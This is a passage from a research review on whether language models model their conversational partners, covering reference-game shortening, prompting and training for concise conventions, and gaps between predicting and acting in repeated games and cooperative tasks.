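A better measure has to account for utterance length. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, review 25 ways of measuring how similar speakers' language becomes. They cite evidence that utterance length alone can shift one popular measure, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.15.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, shows that allowing for reply length can reverse a conclusion. Eberstadt took 707 conversations between people and replaced one speaker's replies with replies from 16 open models. Eight of the models had been trained to follow instructions, and the other eight were the same models without that training. The trained versions had 1.56 times the odds of reusing grammatical structure from the remark they were answering. But they also shared more structure with unrelated remarks,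 and whether a remark came from the actual partner made less difference to their overlap with it. Once Eberstadt held constant how much grammatical structure a reply contained, the trained versions' odds of reusing the partner's structure were 0.60 times those of the untrained versions.

Unusual choices are also useful evidence. In all 16 models, the difference between the real remark and an unrelated one was larger for rarer structures, and the same may be true of words. If nearly every copy of GPT-5 calls a piece a crown, two partners both saying "crown" is not evidence that either influenced the other. But if one director calls it a trident and only that director's partner starts using the word, they have probably influenced each other.

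Using several measures is safer than relying on one, because they can give different results for the same conversations. *ConversationAlign* describes a comparison between real interviews and sham ones with shuffled turns. A measure of how similar the speakers' words were showed no difference between the real and sham interviews, but a measure of whether their words became more or less pleasant together showed more alignment in the real ones.

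The naming test that Ghaleb and colleagues used avoids the problem of long turns. Before and after the game, each player, working alone, named every object in one to three words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between partners' names rose from 0.06 to 0.43. Between players from different pairs, it was 0.07 after the game. Researchers could ask copies of GPT-5 for such names, first without the game's history in their input and then with it. If the copies gave nearly the same names without the history, researchers would need to use different models, or copies with different instructions like those in the GPT-4o experiment.

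## Can the shortening be produced by prompting or training?

Developers can shorten GPT-5's answers by setting its "verbosity" option to low instead of medium or high (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). In OpenAI's example, the model explains why the sky is blue in one paragraph at low verbosity, and adds bullet points about violet light, sunsets and smoke at high verbosity. The developer chose the length in advance, so the short answer doesn't reflect a judgement that this reader needs less explanation.

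If a prompt or some extra training is enough to make a director's descriptions shorter in every round of a repeated reference game, the shortening is weak evidence that the director understands its matcher. If the matcher also finds more of the pictures, the director may be changing more than its style. Researchers have tried instructions, examples of human conversation, and rewards for short descriptions that lead the matcher to the right picture, and some of these helped the matcher more than others.

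### Why a director may know its partner and still be wordy

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) says wordy language models give users a worse experience, use more energy and raise bills. These effects fall on others, and don't change what the model writes unless it is trained or prompted to be brief. The bill for a single message is small. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 58-word tangram description cost a developer about a tenth of a cent. Models have been getting wordier. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the average length of answers to benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year, and fivefold for reasoning models.

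An invented example shows how much depends on the price of a word. A director is describing the ice-skater figure to Mia and rates each option by

score = chance that Mia picks the right card − price per word × number of words

The full description has 12 words and works 95% of the time. The two-word name "ice skater" would work on its own 50% of the time in round 1, then 70%, 85% and 95% in the next three rounds, as Mia comes to connect it with the figure. The director estimates all these chances correctly.

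| Price per word | Full description | Name, round 1 | Name, round 2 | Name, round 3 | Name, round 4 | Name first scores higher in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | No round |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 | Round 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Round 1 |

The name is ten words shorter. With a penalty of 0.02 per word, it is the better choice once it works more than 0.95 − 10 × 0.02 = 75% of the time, which happens in round 3. With no penalty, the director never has a reason to prefer the name, even in round 4, when Mia understands it as well as the full description. With a large penalty, the director uses the name from the start, when it still fails half the time. The director knows the same things about Mia in all three cases, so a failure to shorten doesn't prove that a director lacks a partner model.

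Shortening doesn't prove that a director understands its partner, either. A director that always uses 12 words in the first two rounds and two words after that would match the middle row without knowing anything about Mia. It would differ from a director that tracks its partner when the matcher is slower, like Tom. If "ice skater" still worked only 60% of the time for Tom in round 3, it would score 0.56, compared with 0.71 for the full description. A director that followed Tom's progress would therefore keep the full description, while the one on a fixed schedule would switch to "ice skater".

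Word counts are even harder to interpret outside reference games. Hawkins and colleagues note that people who have established a name for something may use the words they save to add other information, so their messages stay the same length.

A director may become briefer and easier to understand without learning anything about its partner. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model, to describe objects in photographs. They first trained a copy of the model on eye-tracking recordings to predict where a person would look after each word of a description. They then used this copy as the listener and rewarded the speaker according to where the copy predicted a person would look. One version of the reward credited only the words up to the first look at the right object. In tests with human listeners, training cut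 descriptions from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0 and raised success from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%.

Each description in that experiment stood alone, so the model had no earlier rounds to learn from. It had learned which words people in general can do without. A gain in brevity and success is evidence of a partner model only if the gain builds up over the rounds with that partner.

### Telling a model to be brief

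In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) tried increasingly specific prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models played the director in a game that used words instead of pictures, and had to describe household items such as a dustpan without naming them.

The researchers first told the models that every token had a cost and that a shorter message was better if it was sufficient, but messages hardly got shorter. When the researchers added a hint to think about how much information the listener still needed as the game went on, three of the models shortened their messages somewhat but kept changing their words. Messages got much shorter when the models were told directly to use fewer words every round, though the wording was still unstable in three of the four models. Hua and Artzi had also found, in their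 game with photographs, that messages got shorter but kept introducing new words. A matcher gains little from earlier rounds if the director calls the dustpan something else each time.

Only a very detailed prompt produced messages that were both shorter and consistent. Its instructions were to pick out the important words from earlier messages, avoid new ones, and keep a message for the rest of the game once it couldn't be shortened further. The people who wrote the prompt had already worked out how to form a conceptual pact, so the models only had to follow the steps.

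Jones and colleagues tested how much such instructions help a model with human partners. In their second tangram experiment, GPT-5 used either its original prompt or a "humanlike" one, which told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further over the game. The researchers had adjusted this prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled human ones and got shorter at a similar rate. They then compared 39 games with each version of GPT-5 to 32 games between two people.

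With the humanlike prompt, messages were no longer than those in human pairs, and 59% of participants thought their partner was human, which is about what guessing would produce. The figure was 12% for the original version and 84% for human partners. The humanlike prompt also raised participants' ratings of how well their partner took their perspective, used their shared history and adapted to them. The prompt contained no information about the participants, so an impression of being understood can come largely from style.

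Yet these pairs were still clearly less accurate than human pairs and reused less of each other's wording. The new prompt improved accuracy only slightly over the original, and the increase in lexical overlap was too small to distinguish from chance. A director can shorten its messages on its own, but whether they work depends on the matcher. Two copies of GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt were accurate, consistent and brief, so the short descriptions worked for a matcher with the same training.

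Jones and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to length can't explain why mixed pairs do badly. That seems right, but it's less clear what the experiment shows about partner modelling. The players swapped roles after every picture, so half of a mixed pair's accuracy depended on how well GPT-5 understood the person's descriptions, which instructions about how to write wouldn't improve much. The prompt also asked for shorter descriptions over the game whether or not the matcher was following, so a model that could tell its partner was confused would have had to disobey the prompt to help.

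### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi wanted models to shorten repeated references without being told to, so they trained them on examples from 2,000 television scripts. They used a program that finds phrases in a text that refer to the same thing, and kept cases where a later phrase was shorter than the first. In one script, the radio host Frasier tells Roz that he'll be co-hosting "the Seattle Christmas parade", and later signs off with "see you at the parade".

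They used these cases to build pairs of continuations, one for the model to prefer and one to avoid. In about 11,000 pairs, the preferred continuation used the short later phrase instead of repeating the long one. In about 10,000 others, it used the full phrase at first mention instead of the short one. Without this second group, a model might have learned to say "the parade" before specifying which parade.

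The researchers trained the models in two stages. They first taught the models to write a special marker before mentioning something again, while penalizing other changes to their output. They then trained the models to give the preferred continuations a higher probability and the others a lower one. They didn't use the most common method of preference training for this second stage because it can make even the preferred text less likely when the two versions differ by only a phrase.

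They applied this to two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and tested them in the game with household items. Each game had four related items and six rounds, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the matcher.

| Director | Characters per message, first round | Last round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained | 42.1 | 31.0 | −26% |
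| Llama, trained | 48.4 | 41.6 | −14% |

The untrained models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. The trained ones shortened theirs and settled on their wording, adding less than one new content word per message by the end. People's final messages were still much shorter, averaging 17.3 characters. The matcher's accuracy started slightly lower with the trained models than with the untrained ones, then rose to nearly the same level. Training therefore shortened the messages without improving the matcher's accuracy, although the matcher evidently didn't need the words the models dropped.

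The effect also appeared outside the game. In 481 unfinished conversations about subjects such as social security and motor vehicles, the models had to complete an answer that referred again to something already mentioned. GPT-4o judged the trained Gemma's wording more concise than the original's in 121 cases and less concise in 45, and most of the rest were ties. A prompt that explained shortening and gave examples had produced much smaller improvements on this task. Both stages of training mattered, since models that had only learned to imitate the scripts copied their first message in every round.

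However, the examples teach a model to detect that something has come up before, not that a partner has understood it. The selection rule requires only that the later phrase be shorter, not that the same person heard both. In one game, the trained Gemma described the laundry basket as "the big, open container with the handle", and the matcher picked the cleaning bucket. Gemma repeated this description exactly in the next round, then stopped mentioning the handle. The matcher chose correctly from then on, so it had apparently learned from the feedback what Gemma meant. A falling word count and a rising score would make this look like mutual adaptation, although the matcher did most of the adapting.

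Hua, Wang and Artzi say that their models have no awareness of cost or benefit and have only learned the patterns in the data better. They leave it to future work to make a model go back to a fuller description when its listener is confused.

### Rewarding short descriptions that work

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, gave a model an incentive to be brief without using examples of people shortening their descriptions. A director based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 played simulated games with a second model as the matcher. Each game had four similar pictures and five rounds. For every target, the director produced four descriptions, and the matcher guessed the target from each. The software then added one description and its result to the game's history before moving to the next target.

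The researchers looked for the shortest description that had led to the right picture. They trained the director to prefer it to every longer description and to every one that had failed. An invented case shows how this leads to shortening. Suppose the four candidates for the skater are:

| Description | Words | Result in round 1 | Result in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person on one leg with both arms out" | 9 | Right | Right |
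| "The ice skater with arms out" | 6 | Right | Right |
| "The ice skater" | 3 | Wrong | Right |
| "The dancer" | 2 | Wrong | Wrong |

In round 1, the director learns to prefer the six-word description. In round 3, the matcher has the earlier rounds in its input and understands "the ice skater", so the director learns to prefer that. The training compares only descriptions of the same target at the same moment, so it never rewards the director for using fewer words than last time. The descriptions get shorter because the matcher can use the history to understand shorter ones. In terms of the earlier example, the rule puts a small penalty on words, because it never favors a short failure over a long success but favors the shorter of two successes.

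The trained model then directed games with people as matchers, whose only feedback was their choices. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while the matchers' success rose by 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people also responded 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams, partly because shorter messages take less time to read.

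When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, people understood the model better, but its messages were much longer and grew another 7% over a game. The model had learned to repeat whole descriptions that worked. Hawkins and colleagues had predicted this problem for simple theories of human learning, since a speaker who repeats whatever succeeded has no reason to shorten it. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only brevity, the messages were short, but with photographs an AI matcher, GPT-5-mini, did little better than guessing.

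Of the three interventions, this one comes closest to what a partner model should achieve. As a game with the same person went on, the pairs used fewer words and succeeded more often. GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt matched people's brevity but not their accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because Jones and colleagues' players had to choose among ten tangrams and also took turns directing. Vaduguru and colleagues had also trained the image-processing part of their tangram model on people's descriptions of other tangrams, which may have helped it interpret the figures as people do.

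The gain still doesn't show what the director knew about its matcher. Feedback after each choice let people learn the director's names, as GPT-4o-mini did with the laundry basket, so they would have done better in later rounds even if the director had ignored their mistakes. Vaduguru and colleagues report how description length and success changed on average, but not what the model did after a particular person chose wrongly. A director that responds to its partner should return to a longer description after a wrong choice, or try a different one.

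Some people would fail such tests too. Nine of the 30 human directors who described the photographs kept using long descriptions with new words, as did six of the 12 who described tangrams. Hua, Wang and Artzi found the same in 35.5% of their 200 human games and left those games out of the human average because they suspected the players had misunderstood the instructions. The human curves in both papers' comparisons therefore depend partly on the choice of which people to include.

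### Would a trained model start again with a new matcher?

None of the three studies replaced the matcher partway through a game. Jones and colleagues kept each pair together for all 50 turns, and Hua, Wang and Artzi used the same model as the matcher throughout. Vaduguru and colleagues' director played with many people, but it began each game with an empty history, so it had no record of the short description and would naturally give a newcomer a full one. An informative test would keep the old rounds in the director's input and bring in a matcher who hasn't seen them.

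All three models seem likely to do badly in that case. GPT-5's humanlike prompt includes an instruction to keep shortening as the game goes on, whoever is playing. The models trained on television scripts rely on an earlier mention in the text, which would still be there. In Vaduguru and colleagues' simulations, the matcher always had the same history as the director, so the director could have treated every name in its input as known to its partner without doing any worse. These are only predictions, though. The models may have learned from ordinary text that newcomers need more explanation, and a prompt that announces the change might be enough for them to use that knowledge.

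Even with a penalty for using more words, a simulated speaker goes back to longer descriptions for a new partner only if it distinguishes between partners, according to *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020).

Some systems include a separate model of the partner. Vaduguru and colleagues describe an earlier one by Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in which a network learned to predict how a particular listener would respond. The system's descriptions became more successful as it adapted to the listener, but its designers weren't trying to make them shorter. Someone who looked only for falling word counts could have missed that the system explicitly modelled its partner.

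In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) instead changed the weights of an image-captioning model during the game. After each turn, they adjusted the model slightly towards the way its current partner used words. If "two men are sitting on a bench" had worked, the model also raised its estimate that "two men" would work alone. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from ordinary English. They wrote that machines need to be able to return to general expectations with the next person, as people do, but they tested adaptation to only one partner at a time. With their design, starting again could be as simple as reloading the original weights, provided the system is told that the partner has changed.

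## Does a model that can predict its partner act on the prediction?

A director may have worked out that Mia doesn't know geometry terms and still describe the next figure to her as two parallelograms. She would do no better than with a director that had learned nothing about her. To tell the two directors apart, researchers have to measure what a model expects its partner to do separately from what the model does. This is difficult with tangrams, because nobody can calculate the best description. It is much easier in games with two or three moves and fixed points for each outcome, and most of the evidence comes from those games.

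### Scoring predictions and actions separately

Riemer and colleagues divide theory of mind into two abilities, and their account doesn't require an explicit model of the partner. The first ability, *literal theory of mind*, is accuracy in predicting what a partner will do. Their general definition allows any measure of the distance between predictions and reality, and it covers predictions about beliefs and intentions as well as moves. In their experiments, they measure the percentage of moves that a model predicts correctly.

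*Functional theory of mind* is success in choosing one's own actions to fit the partner one has. Its measure is regret, the reward a player misses compared with the best possible play against the same partner. If *r*ₜ is the player's reward in round *t* and *r*\*ₜ is the reward that the best play would have earned in that round, the regret over *T* rounds is

regret = (*r*\*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*\*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ), up to *t* = *T*

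Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret a player would have had by always giving the best reply to its own predictions. If this is much lower than its actual regret, the player could have done better by acting on its predictions.

In this invented game of rock-paper-scissors, the partner always plays rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
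|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | Paper | Rock | Rock | Rock | Rock | 4 of 5 right |
| Model's move | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Scissors | Paper | |
| Points | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best reply to its prediction | Scissors | Paper | Paper | Paper | Paper | |
| Points for that reply | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Playing paper every time would have earned 5 points, so the model's regret is 5, or 1.0 per round. Acting on its predictions would have reduced its regret to 2, or 0.4 per round.

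Random play also scores 1.0 per round less than the best response on average, since it wins, ties and loses equally often. It is the game's equilibrium strategy, but against a partner who always plays rock, it makes no use of that pattern.

### Models that predicted well and played badly

Riemer and colleagues had open models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against partners who each repeated a single move. For comparison, they also wrote a simple program that predicted the partner's next move by counting past ones and learned by trial and error which replies won. Newer models have long since replaced all the models they tested.

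| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 70B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, correctly predicted 92% of its partner's moves but played only a little better than at random. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have scored just 0.119 points per round less than by winning every round. It predicted wrongly 7.9% of the time. If the partner always plays rock, a player who expects scissors will play rock and tie, scoring 1 point less than a win, while a player who expects paper will play scissors and lose, scoring 2 points less. If both mistakes are equally common, the average shortfall is 0.079 × 1.5, or about 0.119.

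The model might not have considered its prediction when it chose a move. To test this, the researchers had Mistral's Mixtral model predict first, then included the prediction in the prompt for its move. Mixtral still lost 0.643 points per round, although 92% of these predictions were correct.

They also told Llama 3 70B its partner's actual next move. It lost 0.238 points per round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed getting the highest reward. The counting program, which knew neither the partner's next move nor the table of points, lost only 0.083.

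A player who knows that rock is coming needs only to know that paper beats rock, which doesn't take theory of mind, so part of the gap has nothing to do with understanding partners. Riemer and colleagues think the models had trouble reasoning over the long record of past rounds. The table of points didn't seem to help, since removing it from Llama 3's prompt reduced the loss from 0.153 to 0.103.

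The predictions may also be less impressive than they look. Each prediction was the move the model rated most likely to come next in the written record of the game. After one player has chosen rock forty times in a row, even a system that only completes text would predict rock. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral to predict the next move, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%. When it reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 34%, which is no better than guessing. Versions of Llama 2 without chat training predicted better than the chat versions but played worse.

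These results mean that a pair may fail to improve in a repeated reference game even if the model has learned about its partner, because the model may not use what it has learned.

### A model that played well and predicted badly

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 in the last row of the table is a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model R1. It played slightly better than the counting program but predicted only 64% of its partner's moves. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have lost about seven times as much as it did.

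A player can do this without paying attention to the partner. If paper won last time, it plays paper again. Riemer and colleagues therefore also tested the model with a partner who did respond to its moves. This partner played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

They also used two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players do best if they choose the same option, but each has a different favourite. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The points differ between games, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

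| Game and partner | Regret per round, distilled R1 | Regret per round, counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, same move every time | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, tit-for-tat | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the Sexes, same move every time | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the Sexes, tit-for-tat | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, same move every time | 0.121 | 0.086 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 4.789 | 0.248 |

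The model did well with every partner who never changed, but with the copying partner it did well only in the Battle of the Sexes. Repeating whichever move scored well before would produce this pattern. In the Battle of the Sexes, if a player sticks to its favourite option, the copying partner chooses that option too. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who repeats paper will only tie, because the partner copies it and plays paper too. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator scores very well once, and then the partner defects in return. Riemer and colleagues don't test this explanation, but a model that repeated successful moves could do well in four of these six cases without understanding what its partner was doing.

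Success with one easy partner is weak evidence that a model understands its partner. If the matcher picks the right figure every time the director says "the ice skater", the director has no reason to change its description, just as a player has no reason to stop playing paper against someone who always plays rock.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied how a distilled version of R1 with 14 billion parameters uses the record of a game to choose a move. The model played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each with 30 rounds, against five kinds of opponent with fixed strategies. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and asked which kind of opponent it was facing and what it would do.

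The model usually identified its opponent before it settled on a move. With an opponent that always cooperated, its answer about the opponent typically stopped changing 40% of the way through the reasoning, while its choice of move stayed open almost until the end. Changes in its answer about the opponent also predicted later changes in its move better than the reverse. The model recognized this opponent 2% of the time before reasoning and 88% afterwards. The probability it gave to the best move, defecting, rose from 27% to 83%. In this case, the model seems to have acted on what it had worked out about its opponent.

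Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The probability it gave to cooperating, the best move, fell from 71% to 35%. In 95% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. As the two players kept defecting, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. The mistake is understandable, because the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection the two kinds of opponent look identical. It could have told them apart by cooperating once and checking the opponent's next move.

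The model could also play well without identifying its opponent. When the opponent moved at random, the model recognized this only 26% of the time but still gave the best move a probability of 87%. It tended to defect when unsure, and defecting happens to be the best reply to random play.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Newer models still show the gap, for example on hard tasks where partners have to share information. On easier tasks of the same kind, some of these models do better at acting than at answering questions about their partners.

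*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the problem the "knowing-doing gap". Its example is a study of GPT-4 by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025). People who play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly tend to take turns. GPT-4 could explain this solution when asked, but did poorly with a partner who alternated. It adapted only when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. The same method didn't close the gap when Riemer and colleagues tried it with open models.

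Some later models coordinated better in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents based on Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end, those based on GPT-4o moderately well, and those based on Llama 3.1 405B hardly at all. However, two agents can coordinate by always choosing the same player's favourite, so this result doesn't show that Claude would have followed a partner who took turns.

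In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared how Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played with the information they appeared to have. To detect that information, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The opponent in their two-move games chose each move with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from past rounds.

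In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the probe's reading. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance from random to optimal play. The researchers found the same pattern when they used the models' statements about the opponent instead. The probe's reading was close to a simple count of the opponent's past moves, so it may not be much of a belief, but a count is enough to play this game well.

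The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to suggest a different opponent. This moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the information about the opponent somewhat influenced their choices. When the researchers put the probe's reading into the prompt instead, the models' play changed a lot but didn't consistently improve.

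The instructions may have widened the gap because they required the models to reply with only a single letter, and the models tended to favour particular letters.

### Five models and a shared pool

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested more recent models in a game about avoiding a collective loss. They chose models that companies might deploy as agents in large numbers: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they haven't paid in. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all of those savings with a known probability *p*.

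If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) units on average, where *p* is the risk of losing everything. The two strategies are equally good at *p* = 0.5. At a risk of 10%, paying nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average, compared with 20 from the equal split.

When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which of the two strategies would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk.

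These answers concern the stakes, not what a partner will do. To test whether models adapt to their partners, Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted players who always paid 0, 2 or 4 units, or copied the rest of the group. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best strategy happened to be paying an equal share.

Most of the models adapted to their partners to some extent, despite the paper's title. When partners paid fixed amounts, the kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in a model's payments to the pool, for every model except Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna paid 4.5 units per game when its partners always paid 4 and would reach the target without it. It paid 8.5 when its partners never paid, although the target was out of reach. Early play can't establish that partners will never change, so some early payments are reasonable.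 Luna stopped paying once the outcome was certain, but Qwen3-235B and Grok kept paying and wasted 8 to 16 units per game.

The original prompt also didn't specify a goal for the player. When the researchers added that only the player's own payoff mattered, copies of Luna paid 7.7 units each at a risk of 10% and 20.1 at a risk of 90%. An unclear goal may therefore explain some of Luna's apparent failure to act on what it knew. The other models' payments still varied little or not at all between risk levels above zero. Strong risk aversion might explain paying at low risk, but not why Claude, Gemini, Qwen3-235B and Grok also paid at zero risk under the original prompt.

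### When partners need to be told something

In all of these games, players can see what their partners have done. In the *EnactToM* tasks (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), they often can't. AI agents, mostly in groups of two or three, share a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a limited number of messages. For instance, one agent may know which cabinet the group needs, while only another can reach it.

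The researchers recorded whether the group completed the task and then asked the agents what the others knew, such as what state another agent thought the fridge was in. They accepted only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so failures should come from how the agents shared what they knew. The table shows the average success rate for a single attempt.

| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: questions | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: questions |
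|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasize that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, although the models answered the questions correctly 45% of the time on average. Because the 45% figure doesn't require three successes in a row, it is fairer to compare it with the completion rate on single attempts. That rate was about 5% for the hard tasks, so the gap is still large.

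On the standard tasks, the models showed no consistent gap between answering questions correctly and completing the tasks. Both Gemini models did better at the tasks, GPT-5.4 did equally well at both, and only o3 and GPT-5.4 mini were clearly better at the questions.

The way the researchers made the two sets probably explains part of the difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples. For the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This favours tasks that are hard to carry out without favouring hard questions, and all seven models answered the questions about the hard tasks better than those about the standard tasks. The hard set shows that current models can know what a partner believes and fail to act on it, but not how often this happens.

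The failures look like failures to take partners into account. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room that the partner couldn't enter.

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, found problems on both sides of an exchange. In their game, MOSAIC, one agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has to lead the other agent to that box, or away from it in the competitive version, by moving, looking, changing its expression and occasionally speaking. The researchers tested 11 open vision-language models with up to 15 billion parameters, each in 200 games.

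Most of the models didn't give consistent signals. InternVL 14B moved and looked towards the correct box when it was supposed to help, but the other agent's final choice was almost unrelated to these signals. Some models reached decent scores by usually choosing the same box, which succeeds whenever the reward is there.

A hybrid system with a separate, hand-designed module for tracking beliefs succeeded in every version of the game, so the game is playable. Yan and colleagues suggest that linking beliefs explicitly to actions may be enough for tasks like this. But they scored only signals and choices, not whether a model was right about what the other agent believed. So despite the paper's title, these models may have acted badly because they had no accurate beliefs to act on. Yan and colleagues also didn't test people or large commercial models.

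### Do better scores help the people who use a model?

Prompts and extra training can raise a model's scores on theory-of-mind questions. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would then benefit more from working with the model. They tried two prompts, one telling the model to think ahead and the other to take the person's perspective, and two kinds of training on theory-of-mind problems. They used two older models, applying all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B, and both prompts and one kind of training to GPT-4o.

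None of the methods significantly improved the results when simulated users worked with the models on exam questions, code or documents. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 83.2 to 83.4 at best, while every altered version of Llama scored slightly below the original. In conversations about mental health and emotional problems, the prompts slightly raised GPT-4o's ratings for qualities such as listening and empathy. The two trained versions of Llama received lower ratings for ethics than the original.

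The researchers then asked 100 people to choose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and discuss it with the models for three rounds. In each round, the participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions, and they showed no clear preference. In the GPT-4o group, people ranked the most popular version first 29% of the time and the unaltered model 22% of the time, but the overall rankings of the versions didn't differ by more than chance.

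Three rounds give a model little time to learn about one person, and some of these tasks hardly require that learning. A maths problem has the same answer whoever asks, so by Riemer and colleagues' standard, a model loses little by treating one user as if they were another. Someone who is upset probably needs a more personal response, and the small gains appeared in the conversations about emotional problems. Even those gains could come from a warmer style that most people would like.

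## Do game-playing agents learn what a particular partner can do?

When a person talks to a language model, researchers can rarely say exactly what the model should have learned about that person. This is easier in games, where researchers can program the partner to be quick at one job and slow at another, then check whether an agent gives the partner the right job.

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid, put ingredients in a pot, ladle the soup into a bowl and deliver it. Both get the same reward for every delivery. They can block each other's way or waste time doing the same job, and in some kitchens it helps to pass things to each other.

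Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with a partner that an agent has never met or trained with. Researchers usually control only one agent, while the partner follows simple rules or a policy it learned earlier.

### Why playing well with everyone isn't enough

Agents often learn Overcooked by playing with copies of themselves, and many then fail with partners they haven't trained with. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) describe trained agents that stopped making progress when people left plates on several counters. Some stood still in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

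The researchers found that this happened because the agents had never seen a kitchen in that state, a simpler cause than a failure to understand the partner. The researchers trained ten agents separately and occasionally paired them up to collect the situations that arise when unfamiliar agents play together. Each agent then trained only by playing with itself, starting its games from these situations.

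| Kitchen | Usual training: with itself | Usual training: with strangers | Wider starting situations: with itself | Wider starting situations: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
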